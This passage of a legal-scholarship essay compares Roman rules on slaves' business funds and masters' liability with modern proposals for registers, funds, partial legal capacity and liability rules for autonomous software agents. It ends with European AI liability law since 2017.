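Izumo proposes that James give the taxi a fund, whose balance Emily can check by holding her phone to the car. If it contains $500, she knows that a $1,000 repair is more than he planned for, and she has to ask him. If she repairs the bumper without asking, she generally cannot recover the excess. If the fund contains $10,000, James has to pay, even if he can prove that passengers do not care about dents. An owner who plans to scrap a car should therefore empty its fund first.

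The fund here does some of the work of authority, because its size tells Emily what James has agreed to in advance. The Roman fund worked differently, since a creditor could claim against it even if the master had forbidden the deal. Izumo departs from Rome in other ways too:

- *Timing.* A Roman judge valued the fund at judgment. Izumo would fix its value when the payment is ready to go through, so that nobody needs a lawsuit to learn the limit.
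- *Visibility.* The cap protects James only if Emily knew, or could have found out, that the fund was too small.
- *The owner's own claims.* Izumo would not let owners lend money to their robots, which removes the Roman master's right to deduct his own claims first.

Izumo stays close to the Roman rule on gains and so fills the gap in Katz's scheme. If Emily repairs the taxi's broken engine, knowing that the fund will not cover the full cost, and James puts the taxi back to work, she can claim the rest from him. This is because he could not have used the taxi without her repair. In the case of the 50,000 order, an owner who kept all the goods would have to pay for what he had gained. The 2018 article, as Özbay describes it, applies the same idea to a robot that pays off its owner's $10,000 debt and then becomes insolvent. The robot's creditor could recover that $10,000 from the owner in addition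 to the fund.

Izumo also sees the fund as a safeguard against mass ordering errors. A right to cancel is no help if the cancellation function fails, as it did in 2005 after a mistaken order for J-Com shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange.

However, slaves had bodies, and Izumo would give a fund only to a unit with clear boundaries, such as a car, a refrigerator or an automated warehouse, and not to software as such. Ten robots should have separate funds of $1,000 each, because one faulty robot could spend all of a pooled $10,000. Izumo also rules out funds for investment, because company law and financial regulation already cover investment. Katz's main examples, programs that trade shares and commodities, would fail on both counts. The digital certificate in Katz's proposal may supply the boundary that Izumo looks for in a body, if the register treats everything done under one certificate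 as the act of one agent.

### Would anyone register?

Kerr, who preferred to adapt agency law, doubted that traders would bother to register programs when they could sign a network agreement. Tom Allen and Robin Widdison had raised the same doubt in *Can Computers Make Contracts?* (1996). Katz answers that such agreements create walled gardens because they bind only the traders who sign them, while a register lets an agent deal with anyone who can look up its entry. He also considers the register simpler to run, and it gives owners limited liability in return for registering.

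This is a good answer for trade between strangers, but within a single exchange, a network agreement can cap liability just as well and can fit its rules to the market. The reward also creates a difficulty that Katz does not discuss. A seller may prefer an unregistered agent that belongs to a large, solvent company, because the company is liable for the whole debt. The register helps the seller mainly when he cannot identify the owner or doubts that the owner can pay. Registered owners might therefore have to offer large funds to attract the best counterparties, and in Katz's scheme a new owner must put up the whole amount in cash.

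Werbach's *Agents, Inc* (2026) proposes a voluntary register with three levels, which would let owners begin with less. The first level only gives the agent an identity, and the second adds legal protections as an incentive to join. The third requires a surety bond, a guarantee that somebody else will pay if the owner does not. Werbach expects the register to produce the information that insurers need before they can cover software agents.

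### Emptying the fund

In another footnote, Katz asks what stopped a Roman master from taking the fund back between the claim and the judgment, and says the question needs further investigation. The Roman rule on withdrawals in bad faith partly answers it. Ulpian gives examples at Digest 15.1.21, which Izumo translates. A master acted in bad faith if he transferred the fund to someone else when he heard that a creditor was about to sue, or if he knowingly let the slave deplete it to harm creditors. He did not act in bad faith if he had used the money to pay another creditor.

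Katz's register could prevent most of this. If the institution refuses to release reserved money, the owner cannot empty the fund at the expense of existing counterparties. He can withdraw the unreserved part, but the next counterparty will see a smaller fund. Some gaps remain, because Katz does not spell out a rule on withdrawals. An owner might take money out in the seconds between a counterparty's check and the reservation, in which case Izumo would make him liable for the amount. If the owner went bankrupt and the deposit still belonged to him, as the *peculium* belonged to the master, his other creditors could try to claim it, unless a statute protected it or the institution had promised to pay counterparties directly.

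The slave's own interest in the fund also protected Roman masters. Slaves commonly used the fund to buy their freedom, so a slave who made a reckless bargain was losing his own savings. Katz mentions this incentive but finds it difficult to apply to software in its current state. A developer can design an agent to conserve its budget, but the agent has no stake in what is left. The owner has a stake only up to the amount of the fund, and counterparties bear any losses beyond it. The remaining check is the institution behind the fund, which can raise its fee or withdraw its cover when an agent keeps losing money.

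## Partial legal capacity and a choice of remedies

With the funds that Katz and Pagallo propose, a software agent remains its owner's property. In February 2017 the European Parliament suggested a bigger change. In a resolution on robotics, it asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", which would have to make good any damage they caused. Parliament was thinking of machines with physical bodies, so most trading and purchasing software would have fallen outside the suggestion. Kurki (2019), in *A Theory of Legal Personhood*, also defines a robot as a mechanical entity, and therefore objects to the name "robot trader" for software that buys and sells shares.

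Several continental writers have looked for solutions short of electronic personhood. Some would give software agents partial legal capacity, meaning some but not all of a person's legal powers. Heine and Quintavalla are more interested in the range of claims that Roman law gave creditors against a master.

### Capacities without a person

German law already has cases of partial capacity. An unborn child can inherit if it is later born alive. In 2001 the Federal Court of Justice held that an ordinary partnership could have rights and be sued in its own name, although it was not a legal person.

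Jan-Erik Schirmer applied partial legal capacity to AI in a 2020 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Personality*. He would treat software agents as legal subjects only as far as their work as servants requires. To prevent misunderstanding, he proposes a statute declaring that they are not persons but can hold certain legal capacities. His model is German civil law, where partial capacity was established long before anyone applied it to software.

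### Teubner's three risks

*Digital Personhood?* (Teubner 2018) describes three ways software can cause a loss that nobody is liable for, and proposes a different legal status for each. The first, the autonomy risk, arises when an agent makes a decision nobody could have predicted. Teubner would make such an agent a limited legal subject that can represent its principal.

In *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, Teubner (2019) counts an agent as autonomous when it has to choose between alternatives by balancing several criteria, and its programmer cannot predict or explain the choice but can only correct it afterwards. A program that reorders chairs whenever fewer than ten are left would fail, while one that weighs price, quality and delivery time might pass. Teubner does not require consciousness, or even the ability to learn.

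In the prevailing German view, only the human principal makes the contractual declaration, even when the software has settled the terms. Teubner calls this an untenable fiction. In his scheme, the software agent makes the declaration in the principal's name and needs only the capacity to represent someone. Critics object that software is not aware of making a binding declaration. He replies that the Federal Court of Justice no longer requires this awareness of people. The court asks whether others may take the conduct as binding and whether the person should have realized this. He thinks a program can incorporate knowledge of that kind.

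Teubner's argument about broken contracts is stronger. Suppose a company's software sends a customer's frozen goods to an unrefrigerated warehouse. If an employee had made this mistake, the company would be liable under section 278 of the German Civil Code. The prevailing view does not apply that section to software, so the company escapes liability if it can show that it broke no duty itself. Teubner objects that a company should not escape liability by giving an employee's job to a machine.

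That is a good reason to change the result, but it does not show that software needs legal capacity. Legislators could make companies liable for their software, as they are for their employees. Teubner thinks the existing rule requires a helper to have legal capacity, but a new rule need not.

For harm outside contracts, many writers favor strict liability, which applies without fault. Teubner objects that strict liability is meant for lawful activities that are physically dangerous, whereas software agents do harm by making wrong decisions. Strict liability rules also usually exclude purely financial loss, which is the loss a purchasing program is most likely to cause. Teubner would make the operator liable whenever the agent's decision was unlawful, even if the operator was not at fault. If a pricing program lawfully undercut a competitor, the operator would owe the competitor nothing.

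The association risk arises when people and software work so closely together that nobody can separate their contributions. Teubner would let the human-machine association become the party to the contract. The network risk arises when many programs interact and nobody can identify the one that caused the harm. In that case, the law would put the participants into a compulsory risk pool.

Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, develop this into three liability rules and apply each to a case.

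| Risk | Case | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A trading program loses an investor more than $20 million | The user who delegated the task |
| Association | Journalists and their software wrongly accuse someone | Mainly the producer, who can recover shares from the others |
| Network | Trading programs amplify one another's orders in a crash | A fund paid for by the industry |

The first case comes from a real lawsuit in which a Hong Kong investor sued a broker for $23 million. Under the rule that Beckers and Teubner propose, the broker would be liable for the program's breaches of contract as if a human assistant had committed them. Beckers and Teubner treat the program's stop-loss order as unlawful, but they do not explain which duty it broke, and losing money on an investment is not by itself a breach of contract.

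In the second case, which is partly fictional, they no longer rely on the association as a party, because it may have no assets. The people and companies behind it would pay according to how much they controlled and benefited from it. For the third case, they propose a fund modelled on the American Superfund for environmental damage. Firms would pay into it according to market share, and a regulator could order them to slow their trading programs. Investors could claim only if the programs had broken a rule, so they could not claim for ordinary market losses.

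These arguments do not depend on Roman law. Teubner compares software agents with corporations, and neither his 2019 argument nor the 2023 article mentions slaves. In *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, Beckers and Teubner (2024) call the agent's delegated power *potestas vicaria*, but they trace this Latin term to theology.

### Personhood in degrees

In *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (2022), Diana Mocanu tries to make the German idea usable elsewhere. Mocanu relies on Kurki's "bundle theory", which treats legal personhood as a collection of separate legal positions, such as owning property or being able to sue. If an entity can have some of these without the rest, the law can recognize partial capacity without creating a new category between persons and things.

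Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor use a related approach in *A Conceptual Framework for Legal Personality and Its Application to AI*. They treat personality as a link between certain conditions and a group of legal effects, which leaves lawmakers to decide whether to include AI. According to *Legal Personhood for Models*, Mocanu endorses their framework with some clarifications. In a later paper, *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli and several co-authors, including Teubner, do not expect courts to grant personhood without legislation.

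The bundle theory also describes a slave's position quite well. Deibel (2021) explains in *Back to (for) the Future* that a slave's contract created a "natural obligation". No court would enforce it, but anyone who paid the debt could not demand the money back. The slave could therefore owe something in law without being a person a creditor could sue.

### A remedy for each use

Heine and Quintavalla adopt Teubner's three categories of risk but concentrate on remedies. They complain that scholars who look to Rome focus mostly on the *peculium*, which was only one part of a system of six actions. In their view, Roman law fitted the master's liability to the way he used the slave, and modern law could offer a similar choice of remedies.

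Their most convincing parallel is with the *praepositio*, the business appointment. An AI's owner would be liable without limit for the tasks the AI was supposed to perform in the owner's business. For anything else, liability might pass to the producer or programmer. If a company used an agent to buy office supplies and the agent bought shares, the seller of the shares would have to claim against the producer or programmer.

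The difference between that appointment and the order behind the *actio quod iussu* reminds them of the European debate over whether to have one standard for all AI or separate rules for different sectors and technologies. They prefer separate rules, with room for experiments. The parallel is loose, because a Roman master chose between an appointment and an order for his own slave, while legislators would choose the rules for a whole industry.

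They suggest that the *peculium* would suit more autonomous agents that make contracts nobody foresaw. The owner would be liable only up to an amount fixed in advance, and insurance could cover harm that does not arise from a contract.

Heine and Quintavalla use the *actio de in rem verso*, which made a master pay for what he had gained, to deal with the association risk. An owner who benefits from joint work by a person and an AI would have to compensate the injured party, even if nobody could tell which of the two had made the mistake. But the Roman action also limited the claim to the gain. If a hospital earned 8,000 euros from an operation in which a surgeon and a robot caused 200,000 euros of harm, the patient could recover at most 8,000 euros under the Roman rule. Heine and Quintavalla treat the owner's gain as a reason to impose liability, but they do not say whether it would still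 limit the amount.

### Pricing programs that collude

Algorithmic collusion, in which pricing programs learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to, is a harder test. Suppose two airlines' programs raise fares by 50 euros. One airline carries 600 passengers and gains 30,000 euros, and the other carries 400 and gains 20,000. Another 200 people stay home because the fares are too high.

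Heine and Quintavalla would use the *actio tributoria*, which made a master share a slave's trading stock with the business creditors. The programs' owners would be identifiable because they had benefited. They would pay into a pool, and a court would decide each victim's share.

However, the passengers are not creditors in the Roman sense. They paid the agreed fare and received the flight, so the airlines owe them no debt that they could claim in the distribution. If a court let them share in the airlines' trading assets, they would compete with fuel suppliers for a sum unrelated to the overcharge. People who stayed at home would have an even weaker claim, since they had no contract and the airlines gained nothing from them.

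A pool also does not settle whether the fares were unlawful. As Heine and Quintavalla explain, a cartel normally requires an agreement, and it is hard to find a meeting of minds between two programs. The Roman remedies do not help, because they all apply only once the slave has incurred a debt. If legislators banned this kind of coordination, the passengers could sue the airlines, which are already legal persons, for 50 euros each.

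The industry fund that Beckers and Teubner propose also pays only when someone can show a breach of duty. But it suits strangers better, because its money comes from a levy on the industry and its regulator can order changes to the programs.

Roman law had a separate rule for wrongs that slaves committed against strangers, under which the master had to pay or hand over the slave. Heine and Quintavalla mention this rule only briefly. Deibel sees its modern equivalent in compulsory insurance backed by a compensation fund, with a ceiling that depends on the AI's market value or the financial benefit it brings. That ceiling has the same weakness as handing over the slave, because a program can cause more damage than it is worth.

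### Which liability came first

Historians disagree about the order in which the praetors introduced the remedies. Gaius lists the actions with unlimited liability first, and the edict, as reported in the Digest, follows nearly the same order but puts the *actio quod iussu* last. According to Heine and Quintavalla, most specialists conclude that limited liability came later. The historian Luuk de Ligt argues the reverse, because masters were at first not liable at all for their slaves' contracts and he thinks it unlikely that the praetors went straight from there to unlimited liability.

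Heine and Quintavalla accept that the evidence cannot settle this, but they draw a policy lesson from it. A legislator who cares mainly about owners will start with limited liability, so that owners can experiment without risking bankruptcy. One who cares mainly about outsiders will start with unlimited liability and relax it later if it holds back business. They suggest that, given de Ligt's account, starting with limited liability for AI is less far-fetched than it may seem.

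The comparison overlooks that Roman and modern creditors start from different positions. If de Ligt is right, the *actio de peculio* gave creditors a claim where they previously had none. Today, the usual rule for automated contracts already makes the user liable for the whole debt. A cap would reduce what counterparties can claim, so its supporters need to offer them something in return, such as the guaranteed payment in Katz's scheme.

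Heine and Quintavalla qualify their comparison with Roman law, which they do not present as a blueprint. They recognize that slaves could think and feel, and did a far wider range of work than AI could do independently at the time of writing. Roman remedies could influence a slave's behavior, while modern ones can give incentives only to the people who make or use the software. A master's liability for wrongs also depended on the slave's fault, which is hard to apply to a program. They suggest asking about "mistakes" or "unpredictable behaviour" instead, but these are different tests, because a program can behave unpredictably without doing anything wrong.

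### Roman categories and the moral objection

Deibel thinks modern lawyers misread Rome when they assume that everything must be either a person or a thing. Gaius divided persons into free people and slaves, even though slaves were also property. Someone who had the right to use a slave woman and take the profits did not get her children, because jurists refused to count them as profits. Deibel also relies on a sentence in Justinian's *Institutes* that divides the law into persons, things and actions, where the Latin word for "or" is the looser *vel* rather than *aut*. This is weak evidence, since the sentence is about branches of law, not about whether one being can be both a person and a thing.

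The other examples do show that describing a slave as a thing is incomplete, and they make partial capacity look less novel. But Deibel himself compares a future AI with some rights to the freedman, who still owed duties to his former master. A freedman was a citizen and could sue, so he had much more than partial capacity.

Deibel calls slavery immoral and warns that the comparison with Roman slavery is not a reason to adopt a "slavery narrative" in modern law. She writes that most Roman slaves suffered inhuman treatment, including torture and sexual exploitation. Commercial law texts say little about this, so someone who reads only those could mistake slavery for a clever way to organize a business. The violence also matters to the legal comparison. A slave had a reason to look after his *peculium* because he hoped to buy his freedom, and he needed to buy it only because someone owned him.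 *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht* also compares the debate over robots with ancient slavery, but describes the old allocation of responsibility as historically superseded.

The reply is that these writers borrow rules about debts and do not defend owning people. Some of the rules did not require a slave. A ship's operator was liable for a free captain's contracts, so a lawyer could explain the appointment rule without mentioning slavery. The *peculium* is harder to separate from the master's power, though sons under their father's power could have one too.

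This reply assumes that software has no interests. If it did, giving it a slave's legal position could wrong it, and rules about paying outsiders would not protect it. Roman law eventually gave slaves some protection. Deibel notes that under Antoninus Pius, a master who killed a slave could be convicted of homicide.

### How much status matters

Simon Chesterman, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020), accepts that most legal systems could create a new kind of person for AI, but denies that the usual arguments show they should. Those arguments compare AI with companies, yet often also rely on the idea that AI is becoming indistinguishable from humans. Kurki separates the question of whether an AI deserves moral consideration from the question of whether it can take an independent part in trade. On Kurki's view, a sufficiently capable AI could be a legal person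 even if it had no moral claims, though this does not make personhood necessary.

*Drive and Agency in the Age of Algorithm Based Decision Making* describes theories of digital personhood as resting on whether society could perceive something as a person. That test would be unstable, since a customer may mistake a simple chatbot for a human. Teubner can answer this objection because he lets the law set its own threshold, which is decision-making under uncertainty.

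Rajagopalan, writing in 2026, considers enforcement more important than status. A judgment against an electronic person is worth little if that person has no money. This is a serious problem for the Parliament's 2017 suggestion, but less so for Teubner's partial capacity, under which the principal pays. Yet if the principal pays in any case, a statute can make the principal liable directly. The statute would still have to define what counts as a wrong decision by software, but it could do so without giving the software any legal capacity.

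### European law since 2017

The Commission did not take up electronic personhood. In April 2018, more than 150 experts opposed it in an open letter, arguing among other things that a legal entity needs human beings to direct it. By October 2020, Parliament had changed its position, stating in a new resolution that AI systems have no legal personality and proposing strict liability for operators of high-risk ones.

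In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives, both still pending when Heine and Quintavalla wrote. The AI Liability Directive would have kept the fault requirement but made claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw this proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

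The other proposal became the new Product Liability Directive in 2024. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to bring it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Only individuals can claim, for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data they do not use professionally. It therefore does not cover an airline passenger who overpaid, or a company whose agent ordered too many chairs. Those claims fall under other rules, and in Germany courts and legislators have yet to decide whether section 278 should cover software.
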